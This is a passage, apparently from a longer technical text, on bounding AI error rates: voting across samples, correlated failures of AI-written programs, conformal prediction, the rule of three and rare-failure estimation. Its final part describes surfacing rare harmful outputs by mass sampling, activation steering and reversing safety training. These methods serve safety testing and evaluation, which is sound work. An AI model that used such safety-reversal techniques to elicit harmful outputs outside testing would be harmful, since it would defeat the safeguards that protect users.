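MAKER calls the model anew for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, it has $j+k$ votes, and that sequence has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, so the right answer wins with probability

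$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the results are:

| Required lead $k$ | Wrong decisions | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long therefore needs only about one more vote per step for the same chance of success. LeCun's exponential decay still applies, but the number of votes per step needed to counteract it grows slowly as tasks get longer.

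Each vote has to cover a small step. If each vote covered 100 moves and $p = 0.99$, only 37% of samples would be entirely right, and the number of samples needed would rise steeply. Short steps with fresh prompts also keep the model's earlier mistakes out of its context. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The software discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses often reflected confused reasoning. MAKER completed every move without an error.

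Its success also depended on the votes being nearly independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, the model was run twice and never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, if every move had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Without the strict rules for discarding responses, they were both wrong much more often. One move needed 18 votes because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg.

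The right answer won that time, but voting can also lower accuracy. If the model picks the right move only 40% of the time and all of its wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the success rate to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 1.7%. One such move would probably ruin the whole solution.

Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. Each position has exactly one right move under the given strategy, so the software can compare answers character by character. The position contains everything the model needs, and nearly all the steps are of the same kind. The researchers could also work out the right moves in advance and measure $p$ before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the puzzle. They gave the model the strategy to test only whether it could carry out a plan. In a preliminary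 experiment with multiplication, a version of the system split up the problems without a ready-made plan and solved every five-digit problem at the highest vote settings.

Most business tasks lack some of these advantages. The shop can vote on an order number but not on the wording of an apology, and if every copy of the model misunderstands the returns policy in the same way, the vote will select the wrong refund by a wide margin.

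### Do the voters fail independently?

Software engineers have studied this question since the late 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

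In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the programs, 48 passed a first round of 200 tests and went on to the million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

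Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

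Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups had no failures at all, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, much closer to the groups' average of 131.

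The worst groups failed 419 times. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, two or more would fail together only about once in two million tests. So on the inputs that triggered the shared mistake, the second and third programs added almost no protection.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a general reason why this happens, even when teams never communicate: some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their reasoning to AI systems that write and check software. Let $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ be the probabilities that two systems fail on input $x$. If their random draws are independent, the probability that both fail on an input from everyday use is

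$$E[b]\,E[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

People usually calculate only the first term, the product of the two systems' average failure rates. The covariance measures how much the systems tend to fail on the same inputs, and it is positive if they do.

Take the earlier case in which the assistant gets the hardest 2% of messages wrong half of the time and never fails on the rest, for an average failure rate of 1%. Two copies are both wrong on a quarter of the hard messages, or 0.5% of all messages, which is 50 times the 0.01% that the product rule predicts. A majority of three copies is wrong on half of the hard messages, the same as a single copy, so three-way voting leaves the failure rate at 1%. If the copies' failures were independent, voting would have cut the rate to 0.03%.

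Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of voting remains in practice. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. A single remaining program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

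They then divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have given:

| Programs in the vote | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Combining models helped much more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt style made hardly any difference. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five programs. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while its best combination, with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. The study didn't include the largest models of its time, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Its baseline also treats all tests of the same broad type as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from hard tests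 rather than similarities between the models, though users lose that benefit of voting whatever the cause.

MAKER and the coding studies differ mainly in the kind of error the models make. On a Hanoi move, the model usually has the right method and makes only occasional mistakes, which another sample rarely repeats. In the missile program, many agents used the wrong method, so they failed on the same inputs every time. Arbuzov and colleagues draw a similar distinction but have no way to predict which kind of error a task will produce.

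The shop can find out by running two models on 10,000 past messages for which staff have established the right refund, and counting the messages that both get wrong. If each model errs on 1% of messages and the errors are independent, the shop should expect about one shared error. If it finds 50, it should not multiply the two failure rates, and it would do better to spend its money on a different kind of check than on a third vote.

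## Conformal prediction: setting an error rate from past examples

The shop can use past messages with known right answers to check whether two models fail together, and also to set a threshold that keeps the assistant's error rate below a level the shop chooses. This second use, called conformal prediction, is relevant to the third premise of the argument against control, that no control can guarantee that a harmful output will not occur. Conformal prediction can't rule out any particular error either, but it is proven to keep errors below the chosen rate on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the proof needs no assumptions about the model and only weak ones about the data.

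### How to set the threshold

As before, the software can compute the model's probability for each of the 200 valid refund amounts. Suppose that the shop wants a short list of amounts for every new message, and wants the list to contain the right amount at least 90% of the time. It could list the likeliest amounts until their probabilities add up to 90%, but the model's probabilities may be badly wrong. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, corrects for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe these steps:

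1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, here 10%, and collect $n$ past messages with known right refunds that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each past message a score that is high when the model was badly wrong. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right amount.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
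4. For a new message, compute the same score for every possible amount, and list the amounts that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 past messages, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the software lists every amount to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 55% to $50 and 30% to $80 for a vague message, the software lists both amounts. If it gives 97% to $50 for a clear message, the software lists only $50.

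### Why the bound holds

The proof, which goes back to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Imagine adding the new message's score to the 99 old ones. Nobody knows this score yet, because it depends on the right refund, but it has some value. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes its rank among all $n+1$ scores equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. The list contains the right amount exactly when the new score is no higher than the threshold, which happens when its rank is at most $k$. The probability of this, called the coverage, is therefore

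$$\frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

because rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$. With 99 messages, the general bound puts average coverage between 90% and 91%. In this case $k$ needed no rounding, so coverage is exactly 90/100.

The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is or how it works. It still holds when the model samples at random, provided that the software treats past and new messages in the same way, because the random draws are then part of each case. So a system can satisfy the first premise of the argument against control and still have a bound on its error rate.

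The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past messages, but the shop has only one set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across such sets. For 99 messages and $\alpha = 10\%$, it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 91% of sets give coverage between 85% and 95%, but 6% give less than 85%, and 46% give less than 90%. With 1,000 messages, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

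A shop that wants to be more certain that coverage is at least 90% can choose a higher score as its threshold. Using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th raises the chance of this from 54% to 97%, but makes the lists longer.

### Sampling a set of answers

Researchers have had to adapt the method to open-ended text because an email, for example, has no fixed list of possible versions. One adaptation generates several answers and returns a set that should contain at least one acceptable answer. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026), a second model gives each answer a penalty. A past question's score is the lowest penalty among its correct answers. For a new question, the software keeps every answer whose penalty doesn't exceed the threshold.

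They tested this on school mathematics problems, with five answers per question from a small Llama model and a target of 95%. They also divided the questions into five groups by difficulty:

| Rule | Sets with a correct answer | In the worst group | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top-ranked answer | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One conformal threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Threshold that varies with difficulty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
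| The same with a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

The single threshold met its target by keeping almost all the answers, and taking the top-ranked answer did better in every column. The penalties probably ranked answers to the same question well but were hard to compare across questions. The guarantee still held, but a set of nearly all the answers helps only a reader who can already recognise the right one.

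A set also can't contain an answer the model never produced. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target must therefore stay below the share of past questions for which at least one sample was right. If all samples are wrong for 10% of questions, no threshold can make 95% of the sets contain a right answer.

### Deleting doubtful claims

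*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method, conformal factuality, that returns a single text instead of a set. It makes a response less specific until the response is likely to be entirely true. A language model splits each response into claims, and the software gives each claim a confidence, such as how often it recurs in five fresh responses to the same prompt. People then mark the claims in past responses as true or false. A past response's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it. The threshold is again the $k$-th smallest score, and the software deletes claims from new responses if their confidence is at or below the threshold.

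A new response is free of false claims whenever its score is at or below the threshold, so the same rank argument applies. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the method deleted the date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations, but kept the name of the newspaper the journalist wrote for. An empty response counts as correct, so the method can reach any target that the number of past cases allows.

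Only about 25% of GPT-4's original biographies were free of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto raised this to about 80% by deleting around half of the claims. On competition mathematics, deleting about 10% of the claims raised the share of responses without false claims by about 15 percentage points. They labelled only 50 responses for each task by hand, and the result varied by about 9 points depending on which responses they used to set the threshold.

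The standard method deleted a much larger share of correct claims in a later test with smaller models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) used generated texts on eight subjects, from biographies to landmarks, and set a target of 80%. The method deleted about 82% of the correct claims from a Mistral model's texts and 81% from a Gemma model's, leaving about four claims per text. The confidence scores, computed from the models' token probabilities, distinguished false claims from true ones poorly.

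Deleting claims one by one also damages reasoning. In a proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational, the claim that $p^2$ is even makes sense only if the text still contains the earlier step $p^2 = 2q^2$. The method in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore evaluates each claim together with the steps it depends on. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, trained a better confidence score for this method. On competition problems with a target of 97%, the original score kept an average of 0.73 out of 7.3 claims per solution, and theirs kept 1.76.

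That is a large loss, because 81% of the solutions contained no error to begin with. In one solution, all 12 claims were correct, but the model used a technique that it rarely repeated in fresh samples. Filtering with the original score deleted all 12 because that score was based on how often claims recurred. Filtering with the trained score, which was also based on how the steps connected, kept 9.

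The same method can also limit omissions. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten a document by deleting sentences while keeping, with a chosen probability, at least a chosen share of the important ones. The threshold for deleting sentences is set using 100 documents in which the important sentences are already known. A doctor and a hospital administrator can mark different sentences as important in the same notes and get different thresholds.

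The summaries may read badly because they consist of the sentences left after the others are cut. Kuwahara and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the text to read more smoothly, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rewritten version, since the model may drop an important sentence. When a model rewrites a filtered response, the risk is instead that it adds a false claim.

### Limiting losses, and declining to answer

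So far every error has counted the same, whether the shop overpays by $5 or by $150. Conformal risk control bounds the average loss instead. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on past case $i$ with threshold $t$. It must never exceed some maximum $B$, and must never increase when the threshold becomes stricter. The software picks the least strict threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

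The extra $B$ is the worst possible loss, assumed for the new case. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, its expected loss is then at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the assistant pays a refund automatically when its uncertainty is below $t$ and otherwise sends the request to staff. The shop wants to overpay by no more than $1 per request on average. The payment system caps refunds at $200, so $B = 200$. With 999 past requests, the shop can choose any threshold at which the overpayments on those requests would have totalled at most $800, because (800 + 200)/1,000 = 1. With only 99 past requests, the bound is at least 200/100, or $2, even if there were no overpayments, so every request has to go to staff. Without the cap there would be no $B$, and the method could not guarantee any limit on the average overpayment.

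A bound on errors per request can make the assistant look more reliable than it is, because requests sent to staff count as harmless. If the assistant answers 10% of requests and gets half of those wrong, its error rate per request is only 5%. The lists of amounts have the same weakness. Suppose a quarter of messages get a list with only one amount, which the shop pays automatically. The 90% guarantee would still hold if all the misses fell in that quarter, but 40% of the automatic payments would then be wrong.

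Xu and colleagues therefore aim to bound both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. The second bound follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of all the answers the model produces are right, and the threshold lets through half of all answers but 75% of the right ones. Then $0.75 \times 0.6 / 0.5 = 90\%$ of the answers that pass the threshold are right. They treat the share of right answers in the sample as the true share, so a user needs to add a margin for sampling error. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75% of the answers their method gave were right.

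Refusing to answer can be better than deleting parts of an answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) uses risk control to keep or reject whole responses. The system samples only from responses whose combined confidence passes a threshold, and it can always decline to answer. On mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion method very often left solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. With whole responses, the solutions the system gave became more complete as the target rose. On biographies, however, deletion scored higher overall because the model judging the results rated a shortened text above a refusal. For refunds, refusing is clearly better, because an incomplete decision is useless and the shop has staff who can take over.

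### A good average can hide a failing group

Conformal prediction provides marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Like the average failure rate discussed earlier, it can hide a group of messages that the system always gets wrong.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. When Rubashevskii and colleagues used one threshold for all eight subjects, the overall result met the 80% target, but the subjects differed widely. These are four of them, with texts from the Gemma model:

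| Subject | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Events | 74.0% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 80.5% | 79.3% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gap can be much wider. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues, one threshold covered 90.2% of all prompts but only 57.4% of those in the worst of ten difficulty groups.

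A customer would like conditional coverage, meaning at least 90% for that customer's own message. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about how the data arise. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), when inputs vary continuously, any method that tries has to return trivial sets. The shop has probably never seen this exact message, and its records can't rule out that the right answer is quite unlike the answers to similar messages. A method that has to cover every such possibility can only list practically every answer. Of the four kinds of guarantee, conformal prediction provides a bound on average, and nobody can turn it into a bound for each input with data alone.

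Weaker promises are possible. The simplest uses a separate threshold for each group, so that the proof holds within each one. The shop must choose the groups in advance, be able to tell which group a new message belongs to, and have enough labelled messages in every group. A 90% promise needs at least nine per group, and with so few, the actual coverage would vary a great deal.

The last column of the table comes from a small network that predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt, without being given the subject. The guarantee of average coverage holds however bad the predictions are, but the improvement for each subject depends on good predictions and is not guaranteed. Ye and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their version, which covers groups defined by features the user selects. In their simulation, it raised coverage in the worst group from 57.4% to 88.7%. The benefit depends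 on selecting features that separate easy prompts from hard ones.

### When new cases differ from old ones

Exchangeability is a strong assumption about a business. Suppose a faulty product causes new complaints that make up 20% of messages, and the lists contain the right refund for only half of them. Overall coverage drops from 90% to 82%, and the software gives no warning. A new version of the model has a similar effect, because the old scores came from the old version.

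The threshold can also change which cases arrive. Once customers notice that short, vague complaints get paid automatically, they will send more of them. A fraudster who searches for such wordings breaks the assumption on purpose, so the bound does not cover the fraudster's messages.

If the shop knows how the mix of messages has changed, it can weight the past cases to match. Suppose complaints about broken goods made up 10% of past messages and now make up 40%. Each past complaint about broken goods then counts four times, each other message counts two-thirds, and the software finds the threshold from the weighted scores. This assumes that the right refund for a given message hasn't changed. Weighting doesn't help with complaints about a product that nobody had bought before, because there are no past cases to weight. Emmenegger and colleagues note that the usual weighted methods don't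 fit their system either, because its threshold affects which responses the model gives.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the error rate after each case. The software starts with a working rate of 10%. After a miss it lowers the working rate, for example by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the lists longer. After a success it raises the rate by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working rate holds steady only when one case in ten is a miss. Over a long run the share of misses therefore approaches 10%, even if the cases keep changing.

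This approach adds a requirement that the software receive the right answer soon after each decision. Customers will report getting too little, but probably not getting too much. The guarantee also covers only the long-run error rate, so the system can fail for days before it adjusts, and it may recover by listing every possible amount. Hittesdorf and colleagues add that nobody has yet extended this approach to chains of claims that depend on each other.

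### Whose labels?

The proof concerns the labels on the past cases, which are sometimes wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their responses themselves because they had found extensive errors in labels by paid online workers. They also counted subjective claims as correct. Larger studies usually have a language model do the labelling. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its labels with people's on 40 claims. The two agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.898 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), and most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. Such mistakes make the filter stricter than it needs to be.

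The promise is weaker if the labelling model mistakenly approves false claims. If 3% of all filtered responses contain a false claim that the model would approve, a promise that 90% are free of false claims becomes a promise of 87%. The share may be higher if the two models have learned the same falsehoods, for the same reason that voters fail together. The shop can estimate it by having staff relabel a random sample.

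### Why 95% is far from enough for catastrophes

At 100,000 requests a day, a 95% guarantee allows 5,000 wrong refunds a day. That error rate may be acceptable for drafts that staff will read, but not when an error could kill someone or empty a bank account.

A smaller error rate requires more labelled past cases. The formula for $k$ gives a usable threshold only if $\alpha$ is at least $1/(n+1)$, so 99 cases can support an error rate of 1% at best, and a rate of one in a million needs 999,999. At that limit the threshold is the highest score in the set, so it depends on a single past case. Hittesdorf and colleagues, who had 202 mathematics problems, found that their method rejected every claim at targets of 98% and above. Estimating very small failure rates by plain testing also requires many cases.

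Catastrophic errors are also likely to be missing from the past cases. A threshold that separates ordinary right answers from ordinary wrong ones may not catch a kind of failure that has never occurred. Risk control can give a disaster more weight, but only if the loss has a known maximum, $B$, and when $B$ is large, $B/(n+1)$ quickly exceeds any acceptable average loss.

Long tasks are harder to guarantee. If an agent makes 20 decisions, each with a 95% guarantee, the 5% error rates could add up to a 100% chance of at least one error. An operator who doesn't know how the errors are related therefore can't guarantee anything about the whole task. The operator can avoid this by treating each whole task as one case and labelling its final result, but then every past case requires a complete run of the agent.

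The shop can sensibly use a conformal threshold to decide which refunds below $200 staff should review, but the threshold can't replace the $200 check in the payment system.

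## How low a failure rate testing can show

A conformal threshold for an error rate of one in a million needs 999,999 past cases with known answers. Direct testing would need about three million cases, with no failures, to show that the refund assistant fails less often than that.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the shop draws test messages at random from those its customers send, and that the assistant gets an unknown share $p$ of such messages wrong. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this to 5% gives

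$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests with no failures, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Engineers call this the rule of three. The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate of $3/n$ or more would pass all $n$ tests at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below $3/n$, which also depends on what the shop knew before testing.

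| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Wrong refunds still possible at 100,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every ten days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 27 years |

The shop receives three million requests in only a month, but someone has to work out the right refund for each one. At one minute per request, that takes 50,000 hours, or almost 30 years of full-time work for one person.

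The assistant also has a good chance of passing only if its failure rate is much lower than the rate being claimed. If its failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. At one in ten million, the chance is 74%. If the shop sees a single failure and leaves the assistant unchanged, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

The best-known use of this calculation is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report on how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The answer was 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

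### Three billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace the number of tests. A common requirement in civil aviation is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the same point with an observer who starts with no opinion about the software. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

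$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Software that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To show an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, testers must already have observed a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, or $10^{-10}$ per hour. A system that only just met this target would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

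Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Testing is more feasible for software that handles separate requests. Butler and Finelli found that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They excluded such systems because flight controls need at least ten inputs a second, but a refund assistant can process years' worth of requests in a few hours if the shop runs enough copies.

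In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their first paper after two decades. They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts about such tests concern the simulation and the method for deciding which answers are correct. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that others had read into their first paper. The lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

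### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some of that evidence exists before testing starts. For example, the shop may know that the assistant is a small modification of one that worked well for years. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have passed the tests.

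Few people can honestly state a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that part. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), researchers have used the method to assess self-driving cars.

Suppose that the shop wants to claim a failure rate of at most $b$, one in a million. Its earlier evidence gives it a confidence of $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, one in ten million, and it has no further opinion. The worst prior that fits puts the whole of $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, the good rate least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$, the bad rate most likely to produce one. After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

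$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean tests for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 0% | No number is enough |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that priors allowing only two failure rates are a way to interpret the evidence cautiously and don't represent the assessor's beliefs. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference.

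The method can save a lot of testing, but most of the saving comes from the confidence the shop already had. Littlewood and Strigini give an example with a target of a million hours and a test of a thousand hours, in which an observer can conclude that the system meets the target only if they nearly believed it before the test. A good record provides limited support. If a developer's last ten systems all met a target, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting it. This assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure similarity for software.

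Prior evidence is more useful for software that may contain no faults. Some of the earlier studies listed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) start from a degree of confidence that the software has none. The shop could reasonably be 90% sure that the few lines of code comparing a refund with $200 are free of faults. After a million tests without a failure, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that confidence gives an expected failure rate of about one in 25 million. Nobody has grounds for such confidence in a language model's judgement about refunds.

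### Failures too rare to sample

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single test at temperature zero can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B looked as safe as Llama at temperature zero, but with 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to fewer requests, 63.9%.

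Drawing more samples eventually takes too much compute. Any feasible test will almost always find zero failures whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of estimating probabilities far below one divided by the number of samples. They studied a simple case in which the inputs are random, the model decodes greedily, and the failure is a single token.

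One solution is importance sampling, which makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from an altered model $q$ that fails often, and estimates the real model's failure probability as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $p$ is the real model's probability for an output and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the refund assistant writes one particular promise of $900 with probability one in a million, and an altered version writes it 10% of the time. Among 1,000 samples from the altered version, about 100 contain the promise. Each counts as $10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ of a failure, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5}/1{,}000$, or one in a million. Sampling the assistant directly would take a million draws on average to see the promise once.

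Angell and colleagues made refusals less likely by adding a vector to their models' internal activations. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, created the altered model by reversing safety training. Let $p_M(v)$ be the probability of a token before the training and $p_N(v)$ its probability afterwards. The software samples from

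$$p_\alpha(v) \propto p_M(v)\left(\frac{p_M(v)}{p_N(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values go beyond the original, towards whatever the training suppressed. In the main example, the training taught a Qwen model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from either model typically contained no failure, but at $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The software then estimates the failure rates of the original and trained models by extrapolation, treating the logarithm of the failure rate as linear in $\alpha$ and calculating the slope from the token probabilities of the failed samples.

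Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates that the researchers had counted directly, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. The results were less even for longer programs with several possible faults. These are some of them, in failures per 100,000 samples, with importance sampling applied to the same samples for comparison:

| Security fault and training step | Counted directly | Straight-line estimate | Importance sampling |
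|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption, step 8 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Resource exhaustion, step 10 | 19 | 36 | 21 |
| Predictable encryption, step 10 | 12 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Predictable encryption, step 7 | 390 | 1,960 | 515 |
| Unsafe data loading, step 8 | 10 | 9 | 110 |
| Unsafe data loading, step 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |

Importance sampling gave badly wrong estimates where the altered model rarely wrote the faulty programs that the real model wrote. An estimate of 0.2 when the true figure is 12 would give a tester dangerous false confidence, and the tester can't detect the error without the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. The direct counts are also rough, since some are based on as few as five failures.

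Other methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If one input in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on through nine levels, the probability of reaching the last is $10^{-9}$, though no single step is rarer than one in ten. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the real model but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished texts whose internal signals suggest a failure is near.

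### From a few hundred queries to a deployment

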